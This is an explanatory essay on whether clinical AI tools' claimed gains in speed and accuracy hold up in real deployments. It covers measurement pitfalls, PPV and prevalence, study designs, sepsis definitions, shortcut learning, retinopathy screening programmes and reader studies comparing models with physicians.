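# Do the speed and accuracy gains promised for clinical AI hold up in deployed systems?

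## What is promised, and how speed and accuracy are measured

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of diagnosis or treatment, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan, warning that a patient on a ward is getting worse, or suggesting a possible diagnosis to a doctor. Hospitals already use many of these tools. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of a review by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and affiliated health systems. The usual claim is that these tools read faster than clinicians and make fewer mistakes.

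There is published evidence for the claim. *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 studies that compared AI, or clinicians using AI, with clinicians working alone. Diagnosis took less time with AI in 44 of them, and over 99% less in several. Of the other seven, six measured only how much less material clinicians had to look at, and one found that diagnosis took longer. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Chari, Abdelmageed and colleagues, 2026) described AI's accuracy in radiology and dermatology as "comparable or superior to that of clinicians", based on six studies from 2016 to 2019 that all scored models on stored data.

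Forty-four out of 51 is much weaker evidence than it seems. Jeong and colleagues searched for studies of models that "improved the diagnostic efficiency of clinicians", which partly explains why they found so many. In 13 of the 44, the AI made the diagnosis alone, so the comparison was between a computer's running time and a person's reading time. In one of those 13, on bone scans used to look for cancer that has spread, the AI took 99.88% less time than the clinicians. When clinicians consulted the AI, they became more accurate but took longer.

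The only study that found a slowdown, on prostate MRI, timed the AI in an ordinary hospital workflow. Uploading the images took 10 to 20 minutes, and reading time rose by about a tenth. Another study did not count the time needed to enter data into the AI system, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that others may have left it out too. The comparison groups were also small, with a median of four clinicians. The review reports that the AI's accuracy was at least comparable to the clinicians' in every study, but it also describes a brain aneurysm detector that raised significantly more false alarms than the clinicians did.

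None of this makes the 44 studies wrong. It does mean that "faster" and "more accurate" need exact definitions before anyone can check them.

### Four kinds of tool

Image detection tools look for a particular finding, such as a fracture, a lung nodule or a polyp, and mark it for the clinician. Most commercial ones use a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from large sets of labelled images, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026).

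Triage software also analyses images, but its purpose is to change the order of work, by moving suspicious scans to the front of the reading queue or alerting a specialist. A radiologist still reads every scan, so even a perfect triage tool would not necessarily make any single reading faster or more accurate.

Risk prediction tools use a patient's records (blood results, vital signs, past diagnoses) to estimate the chance of a bad outcome. Chari and colleagues include a model, built on data from more than 700,000 patients, that predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. That interval is the lead time, which is how long before diagnosis or treatment an alert appears. The patient benefits from it only if a clinician sees the alert, believes it and can do something useful in those hours.

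Language-model assistants generate text to answer a doctor's question, propose a diagnosis from a written case, or comment on a consultation. Some of the boldest claims in clinical AI are about these assistants, including that they are "superhuman", but some of the evidence for them is the furthest from clinical practice. Handler reports a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

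All four kinds of tool exist both as research models, which researchers score on stored cases, and as deployed systems, which run on real patients in routine care.

### Measures of accuracy

Every accuracy figure needs a reference standard, the best available verdict on whether the patient has the condition. For a suspected tumour that may be a biopsy. For a faint fracture on an X-ray it may be a CT scan, or only the agreement of two specialists. The choice of standard can bias the result. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found one study of AI-assisted chest X-ray reading in which the radiologists being assessed had also supplied the reference standard.

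Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Neither means much without the other, since a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

Sensitivity is hard to measure in screening because doctors don't biopsy the thousands of women whose mammograms look clear, so missed cancers are found only later. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds that the earlier round did not detect. Counting them is the closest a screening programme can get to counting the cancers it missed.

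Most models produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity. Choosing the threshold is more a medical question than a statistical one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively on every woman whose estimated probability is above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each woman who has cancer. At a threshold of 5%, they accept up to 19. Clinicians from different countries, asked for a reasonable threshold, gave answers from 5% to 40%. A published sensitivity therefore reflects someone's view of these trade-offs, whether or not the researchers state it.

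The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The AUROC is a fair summary of how well a model ranks patients, but it measures only ranking. The ovarian model has an AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. They conclude that no AUROC is high enough by itself to make a model useful.

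### What a flag is worth

A clinician looking at an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to have the condition. Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives that probability. It is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. PPV depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the condition.

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence. Among all the people tested, a share p has the condition, and the test flags a fraction Se of them, which gives Se·p true alarms. The remaining share, 1−p, does not have the condition, and the test wrongly flags a fraction 1−Sp of them. The PPV is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

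PPV = Se·p / (Se·p + (1−Sp)(1−p))

Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it to 10,000 people at three different prevalences.

| Prevalence | People with the condition | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 850 | about 61% |
| 0.6% | 60 | 54 | 994 | about 5% |

The test is the same in every row, but nine in ten alarms are right at 50% prevalence and only about one in twenty at 0.6%. Even at 0.6%, the test would still be good at ruling out the condition, since only 6 of the 8,952 people it left unflagged would have it. For half of its alarms to be right at that prevalence, its specificity would need to be about 99.5%.

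These prevalences are realistic. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues describe a mammography study from Singapore in which 250 of the 500 women had cancer, and a Swedish screening trial in which radiologists using AI found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. The middle row is a little below the rate at a Spanish emergency department, where 48 of 261 bone X-rays showed a fracture. Researchers include many diseased cases in their test sets because a set with only six cancers would measure sensitivity very poorly. But readers can be misled if they assume that the reliability in the first row also applies to the third.

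Doctors and patients also make this mistake when no AI is involved. A blood test for prostate cancer has a sensitivity of roughly 86%, meaning it comes back positive in about that share of men who have the disease. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* opens with the tempting but false inference that a positive result therefore almost certainly means cancer.

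The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats that as a sound working assumption, with the caveat that both can change in practice. A clinic with fewer sick patients may also see milder disease that is harder to detect, and the real PPV would then be even lower than the table shows.

### Four things called speed

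The first measure of speed is the model's computing time, from receiving the data to producing an output. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) lists computing times from 2.3 seconds, for a model that detects bleeding in the brain, to 21.4 hours, for one that analyzes eye scans. Several of the 99% reductions in the review by Jeong and colleagues come from comparing a model's computing time with a human's reading time.

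Reading time is how long the clinician takes to interpret an image, including time spent checking the AI's marks, so even a very fast model can lengthen it. In two studies, radiologists looked at the AI's output after finishing their own reading, which added 22 seconds per case in one study and 23 in the other.

Turnaround time runs from the end of a scan to the radiologist's report. Much of it is usually waiting, which triage software aims to shorten. In a US study of scans showing a blood clot in the lung, tabulated by Wenderott and colleagues, average turnaround fell from about 60 minutes to 48 after the hospital introduced triage software. Average reading time fell by only 12 seconds, from 26.5 minutes, so whether the tool looks useful depends on which time is reported.

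The last measure is time to diagnosis or treatment, which is the one a patient would care about, but researchers seldom record it. Of the 33 studies in the same review that measured time, one reported time to treatment under that name, and it found no statistically significant difference.

"Turnaround time" can refer to intervals with different starting points. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) report that average turnaround for chest X-rays at a Singapore hospital fell by 90.6%, from 876 minutes to 82. They measured from when the radiologist began a reporting session, not from when the patient left the scanner, and they warn that the figure is not a patient's waiting time.

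Faster reading cannot explain an average fall of 13 hours. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 X-rays, about 130 each if they shared them evenly, and with AI the median film took a minute and a half less. At that rate, each radiologist would finish the last film a little over three hours sooner, and the time saved by each earlier film would be smaller. Most of the difference probably came from how the two sessions ran. In the first, the radiologists worked through live lists over three months, and in the second they went back to a saved set of the same films.

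### What each kind of study can show

Nearly all the evidence on clinical AI comes from five study designs: retrospective scoring, reader studies, silent runs, before-and-after comparisons and randomised trials. They are listed in order of how much they can show, from least to most.

In retrospective scoring, researchers run a model on stored cases and compare its output with the reference standard. This can show that the model picks up a real signal, but it misleads because the stored cases often come from the same hospitals and machines as the training cases. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a review of 535 radiology studies in which 98% were retrospective and only 31% tested the model on outside data. Where a direct comparison was possible, performance on outside data was 6% lower on average and 44% lower in the worst case.

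In a reader study, clinicians and a model judge the same stored cases outside routine care. This allows the comparison with humans that retrospective scoring lacks, and some reader studies also have clinicians read with and without the AI. But the readers have no queue or phone calls to handle and don't know the patients' histories, and disease is often far more common among the cases than in a clinic.

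A silent run is a period in which a model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one in Toronto, for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on stored cases but 0.50 on new patients, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team had also suspected the patients' ages and which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these changed almost nothing. After retraining, the AUROC in a second silent run was 0.91.

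More scoring on the original stored images would not have caught that. A silent run cannot show whether clinicians would act on the scores, or act well. It also requires someone to establish what was wrong with each patient, and that step is often missing. Across the 75 silent evaluations in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, nearly all the papers reported figures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against the patients' actual condition.

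A before-and-after comparison measures the same thing, such as turnaround time, before and after a hospital switches the tool on, so it includes how clinicians respond to the output. But other things change over the same period. New staff, a quieter season or a second scanner can also shorten a queue, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the AI's. Wenderott and colleagues rated 45 non-randomised studies of AI in real imaging departments, including before-and-after comparisons. They judged one to be at low risk of bias, 28 at serious risk and 12 at critical risk.

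The order of these middle designs is debatable. A careful silent run gives better evidence than a sloppy before-and-after comparison, and a silent run tests only the model, while a before-and-after comparison tests the model together with the people using it.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, scans or clinics get the AI. Other changes then affect both groups alike, so a difference between them is good evidence that the AI caused it. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials had positive results on the primary endpoint, the main outcome of a trial.

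A randomised trial can still have a small sample, take place at a single enthusiastic hospital or measure an endpoint that no patient would notice. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises a review by Lam and colleagues of 39 trials of AI-assisted tools. More than half took place at a single centre, only a fifth were at low risk of bias, and a third reported how patients responded to treatment.

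## Judging whether the medical problem is well defined

Before reading any study of an AI tool, a hospital can learn a good deal about it by asking whether its task has a clear right answer. A radiologist can settle within the hour whether a head scan shows bleeding, but two doctors may still disagree the next day about whether a ward patient was "getting worse" at three in the morning. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all measure how often the tool agrees with the right answer, so they are unclear when that answer is unclear.

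### Six conditions for a reliable model

The reference standard has to be independent of the decision the tool is supposed to improve. If "has the disease" means "a doctor treated the patient for it", a model that only predicted what doctors do would score perfectly, even on patients the doctors misdiagnosed. A biopsy or an ultrasound mostly avoids this problem, though a doctor still decides who gets one.

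Staff or machines should capture the input the same way each time, because a model learns patterns in its training data that come from the camera, the lighting and the file format as well as from the disease. Even a small change can make a model fail. The Toronto kidney model failed its first silent run mainly because of a change in file format.

The training cases also need to resemble the patients the model will be used on. A narrow model has no general medical knowledge to apply to a patient unlike anyone in its training data, but it usually returns a score anyway. So a hospital has to know who was in the training set, which vendors do not always publish.

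The output should also lead to a clear next step. "Possible weak heart, consider an ultrasound" leads to one cheap test that can confirm the problem or rule it out. "Risk of deterioration: high" leaves the clinician to work out what is wrong, and different clinicians will respond differently. This condition is more about how the tool is used than about the model, because a score can be correct without changing the patient's care.

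The last two conditions are a stable setting and errors that come to light quickly, and they also help to decide when a human expert's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other experts with good intuitions, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition is trustworthy when the environment has regular links between cues and outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

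Kahneman and Klein thought formulas could beat people where the cues are weak, because a formula applies them consistently. But they would use one only if there was a measurable outcome to predict, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions would make the formula obsolete. Conditions in hospitals change all the time, with new scanners, guidelines and kinds of patient.

Most deployed models don't learn from their mistakes unless someone retrains them, so feedback has to reach the people who run the system. A missed brain bleed usually surfaces when a radiologist reads the scan, but a cancer missed on a screening mammogram may surface a year or two later as an interval cancer, after the model may have read many thousands more mammograms.

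### One sepsis model and three definitions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. No single test confirms it, and researchers, regulators and public health officials each define it differently. A model's measured accuracy therefore depends on which definition its evaluators choose.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of definition matters. They tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern United States, after training it on the system's own patients. The model scored adult patients every 15 minutes in a silent run lasting five and a half months in 2024. The analysis covered 198,494 hospital stays and emergency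 visits and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | What marks the onset of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | A culture (a lab test for infection) or antibiotics | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | At least two signs of inflammation, plus organ dysfunction | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
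| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs and lead times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

The definitions differ because they were written for different purposes. Sepsis-3 was designed to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, so it defines infection broadly. The Adult Sepsis Event covers only patients who also had a sustained course of antibiotics, which excludes many whose doctors started the drugs as a precaution and then stopped. SEP-1 uses older criteria based on signs of inflammation.

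This model's AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1 but 0.85 under another definition of sepsis, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the higher figure. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC even though the team had trained the model on Sepsis-3. One plausible reason is that the signs of inflammation in SEP-1 are vital signs and blood results, which the model also takes as inputs, so it may partly be recognising the definition itself. The higher AUROC didn't make the alerts more trustworthy, as the PPV was best for Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met that definition.

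Two of the definitions, Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, are also not independent of clinicians' decisions. Under both, a patient has sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture or antibiotics. If nobody suspected the infection, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and an alert that caught it would be counted as a false alarm.

Dutta and colleagues checked whether the model was only following doctors' existing suspicions. Discarding every score from after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics barely changed the results. But when they discarded scores from after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose in the same analysis, so the mix of patients had probably changed too, which makes the fall hard to interpret. In their discussion, Dutta and colleagues nevertheless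 report no significant loss on any of the sepsis definitions.

The choice of patients matters about as much as the choice of definition. Patients went home from the emergency department in roughly two thirds of the encounters, and most of them are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among the 43,247 patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

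An accuracy figure for sepsis means little without the definition and the patient group, and nobody can rank two vendors who used different ones. A hospital whose regulator judges it on SEP-1 has a reason to care about that measure, but its doctors want to know which patients have a dangerous infection that needs treatment now, and none of the three definitions quite captures that.

### What a clinician does with a flag

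Two randomised trials in primary care are a fair test of whether having a single next action matters. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) compare them in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review of ten AI studies. Both tools looked for an underdiagnosed condition in patients already visiting the clinic. One found more cases than usual care, while the other found no more until the researchers added a questionnaire.

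The tool that worked reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that clinics already make routinely. It looks for a low ejection fraction, which means the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Ultrasound measures this directly. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, randomised 120 primary-care teams, whose 22,641 patients had no known heart failure. Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the AI group were newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction, compared with 1.6% under usual care.

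When the tool returned a positive result, the clinician received an email suggesting an ultrasound, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. More emails followed if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason for declining.

Only half of the flagged patients in the AI group had an ultrasound (49.6%, against 38.1% with usual care). Among all flagged patients, 19.5% had a new diagnosis in the AI group and 14.5% with usual care. If every diagnosis came from an ultrasound, about 39% of the scans of flagged patients found a weak heart in the AI group, and about 38% with usual care. The yield per scan was almost the same, so the gain among flagged patients seems to have come from doing more scans. The similar yield also suggests that clinicians missed cases among the flagged patients who weren't scanned.

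Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled this trial with one in Taiwanese hospitals and one among pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Screening produced one extra diagnosis for every 204 people. The text rates the certainty of that finding as high, but the summary table rates it as low. The low rating seems more accurate, because the clinicians knew which patients had the AI and the Nigerian trial also used a digital stethoscope. Extra diagnoses also don't establish that patients benefit, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026) points out that neither the US trial nor the Taiwanese one could show whether patients did better, because neither was designed to measure that.

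*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that estimates dementia risk from a patient's existing records. The trial randomised nine Indianapolis clinics, with 5,325 patients aged 65 or over, to usual care, the model alone, or the model plus a ten-question form for patients. Over a year, clinicians diagnosed dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 12.4% of patients under usual care, 10.3% with the model alone, and 15.4% with the model and the form. The difference between usual care and the model alone could easily be chance.

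No single test like an ultrasound can confirm dementia. The alert recommended one action, referral to a memory clinic, but that began a long work-up that included an interview with someone close to the patient, a neurological examination, memory tests, brain imaging and blood tests. With the model alone, clinicians ordered these assessments no more often than under usual care (27.8% of patients against 29.0%).

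The combined group's higher diagnosis rate was not mainly due to the questionnaire supplying the missing evidence. Only 476 of the group's 2,301 patients completed the form. Clinicians diagnosed 290 of the 1,825 who did not, or 15.9%, which is slightly higher than the rate among those who did.

Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made clinicians trust the model more. They may be right, but differences between clinics could also have contributed, because each group had only three clinics, one clinic in the trial had just 27 eligible patients, and no group used the questionnaire alone.

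The model did pick out patients who were more likely to be diagnosed. Among the 1,825 patients without a completed form, clinicians diagnosed 24.0% of those it flagged and 11.3% of the rest. The two trials fit the idea that an accurate score leads to a diagnosis when the next step is clear, but they don't prove it, because they also differed in disease, setting and type of model. Jain and colleagues rate the evidence that AI finds more cases in primary care as low in certainty.

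### Photographs that the software cannot read

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually without early symptoms, and models can look for it in photographs of the place where the nerve enters the eye. Across 48 studies of such models, the pooled sensitivity was 92% and the specificity 93%, according to *Progress in the Synthesis of Evidence in Glaucoma* (2026).

In a trial in two Australian general practices, which Jain and colleagues include in their review, the software detected glaucoma with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 94.6%. Those figures cover only the 277 of 414 recruits whose photographs the software could analyse. If unusable photographs were equally common in people with and without glaucoma, the software caught only about 43% of the glaucoma among everyone recruited. The real figure may well be lower, because older people are more likely to have both glaucoma and the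 cloudy lenses that spoil a photograph. Udenia, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Care*, also name clouding in the eye and poor images as limits on AI screening. Glaucoma is also a less settled target, since specialists usually combine the look of the nerve with eye pressure and a visual field test.

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is a better-defined problem. Specialists share a grading scale, and the signs are visible in a photograph of the retina. Google built one of the best-known models for detecting it and took the model to Thailand in the late 2010s. The country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there had been sending photographs away for a specialist to read, which could take ten weeks. The model could in principle return a result in ten minutes.

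For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use Google's deep learning system at 11 clinics. Google's engineers had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections delayed other results. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

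The research team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The model itself did well in a larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and specificity was almost identical. Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer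 AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025) reports that about a million of them are planned for Thailand.

The best evidence from routine use comes from India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) took random samples about once a quarter from more than 600,000 screenings at 45 sites. Among photographs clear enough to grade, the sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and the specificity 96.4%. The model under-graded four severe cases as moderate, which still sent them to a specialist. Several of the researchers work for Google. The study kept only photographs on which three graders reached agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

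Poor photographs remained a problem even in this well-run programme, where staff took up to three photographs of each eye and dilated the pupils if all three failed. The model rejected 947 of the 4,537 sampled photographs (20.9%), while the human graders rejected 596 (13.1%). So the human graders could read at least 351 photographs that the model could not. The model graded 674 as moderate or worse retinopathy, so it sent more people to a specialist for a poor photograph than for retinopathy at that level. Patients over 60 had about twice the rejection rate of younger ones.

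Engineers could lower the image-quality threshold, but Brant and colleagues explain that they set it high to keep the grading accurate. Part of the 97% therefore comes from rejecting poor photographs. A clinic that wants to know how many patients the tool can handle has to include the rejected photographs in the total.

### Shortcuts and badly chosen labels

A model can learn the wrong thing even when its task looks well defined. Training rewards a model for matching the labels on its training cases, however it does so. If something unrelated to the disease correlates with the label, the model may use that rather than signs of the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning.

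In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The model's AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

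A neural network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost every time, partly from the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. This shortcut could account for a good part of the 0.93 AUROC, but nobody can say exactly how much.

A badly chosen label causes a different failure, in which the model accurately predicts the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) describes the standard example. US health systems used a commercial model to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but trained it to predict the cost of care, which is easy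 to read from insurance records.

The model predicted patients' health costs to decide who needed extra help. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model gave Black patients lower scores, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to have the model predict a combination of cost and health, the bias fell by 84%.

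Testing at another hospital often exposes a shortcut, because the misleading clue is missing there. It would not have exposed the problem with the cost label, because the second hospital would have checked the predictions against its own costs and found them accurate. Finding that kind of problem requires someone to ask what the label stands for. The same question applies to sepsis definitions that depend on a doctor's order for antibiotics.

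### Reliable without being better

Apart from the trouble with photographs, detecting diabetic retinopathy meets the six conditions about as well as any task in medicine. If a well-defined problem guaranteed a gain over clinicians, we should see one here.

In England, the accuracy gain from using AI to screen for retinopathy is small at best. A 2026 review in the magazine Retinal Physician describes a test of eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in London. Human graders had caught 96.4% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, and the systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5%. The systems differed far more in false alarms, wrongly flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of the visits with no visible disease. Depending on the system, about 26% to 77% of visits would no longer need human grading. In an earlier comparison of seven systems on images from US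 veterans, most did no better than human graders.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports a similar spread in India's public health service. The systems' sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and their specificity from about 14% to 96%, so the choice of product mattered a lot even though the task was the same.

The comparison changes where few patients would otherwise see a grader. The same magazine review cites a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye clinic. This gain comes from convenience, so it would remain even if the AI were slightly less accurate than the specialist.

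A reliable model needs a clear reference standard, consistent input and the other conditions. Without them, nobody can say what its accuracy figure refers to or expect it to hold next month. But meeting these conditions doesn't make the model better than a clinician, because much of what makes a task learnable for a model, such as clear answers and plenty of similar cases, also makes it learnable for people. In an established screening programme, the people doing the screening may already catch 96% of the worst disease.

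## Comparing a model with clinicians on the same cases

Whether a model beats clinicians depends on the clinicians as much as on the model. The graders in London's eye-screening programme missed so little that the software could hardly do better, but clinicians elsewhere miss far more. Researchers usually compare the two in a reader study, and three prominent ones appeared in 2026. In the first, a language model diagnosed emergency patients correctly more often than senior doctors did. In the second, a Microsoft system beat general physicians by a wide margin on simulated cases. In the third, experienced dermatologists narrowly beat the best AI at identifying skin lesions.

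### Six checks for a fair comparison

The clinicians and the model should have the same information. A radiologist who judges a single image without the referral note or last year's scan will do worse than she would at work. A model can also have an easily overlooked advantage if its input includes notes in which a doctor who examined the patient has already recorded a diagnosis.

The cases should resemble the ones the model would be used on in practice. A generalist who fails on the rare diseases that researchers like to include, because difficult cases separate good clinicians from mediocre ones, may be very good with the chest pains and infections of an ordinary shift. The share of patients who have the condition matters too, because positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer.

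Clinicians in the comparison should have their usual resources. Doctors look things up, phone colleagues and ask patients to come back next week. A test that forbids this is partly a test of memory, which gives a language model an advantage.

The clinicians should also be the people who would otherwise do the job. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, ten physicians worked on the same hospital cases as an AI agent, under identical conditions. Four were board-certified doctors with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other six included a doctor who had just passed the licensing exam, a radiologist, and a blood and cancer specialist with 15 years' experience. An average over all ten wouldn't describe the doctor a particular patient is likely to see.

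The reference standard should be independent of both the model and the clinicians. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* scored seven language models on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, treating the urgency level assigned by the hospital's own physicians as the right answer. The best models agreed with the physicians on 61.7% of patients. This figure measures how closely the models matched those physicians, so any case where a model judged urgency better than they did would have counted as an error.

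The last check is that the comparison uses one threshold. A clinician who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, so there is no clinician AUROC to compare with the model's. The model's AUROC also covers every threshold, including many that no hospital would use. The fair method is to fix the model's threshold before anyone sees the results, then compare its sensitivity and specificity with the clinician's. Researchers who choose the threshold afterwards can pick the one at which the model happened to do best.

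### Emergency patients in Boston

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in Science on 30 April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, on real records from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the published title omits "superhuman".

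The team picked patients at random from a two-week period and used each record as it stood at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's evaluation; and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two attending physicians (senior, fully qualified doctors) listed the most likely diagnoses, up to five. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

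The medical reference service epocrates reports that, at triage, o1 was correct for 67.1% of the 76 patients in the published study, and the two physicians for 55.3% and 50.0%. Those percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 patients. The preprint, which had 79 patients, gives the results at all three points.

| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
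| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients at triage to three at admission. The study had so few patients that each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, and two physicians are a very small sample of the profession.

This study does well on several of the checks. The patients were real and randomly selected, and o1 and the two physicians read the same text. The blinding also worked, since both graders answered "can't tell" for more than 80% of the lists when the team asked them to guess the source. The graders had also established each patient's final diagnosis, but they used the whole medical record, including follow-up visits, so the diagnosis didn't depend on what o1 or the physicians had written.

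The case mix is less convincing because the team sampled only patients whom the hospital went on to admit. In the sepsis study at Mass General Brigham, roughly two thirds of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. A triage nurse has to pick out the seriously ill from everyone who arrives, and the Boston study could not test that. It also could not measure false alarms in the usual sense, because a wrong entry on a list of five had no consequences. In a real department, it might lead to an unnecessary scan.

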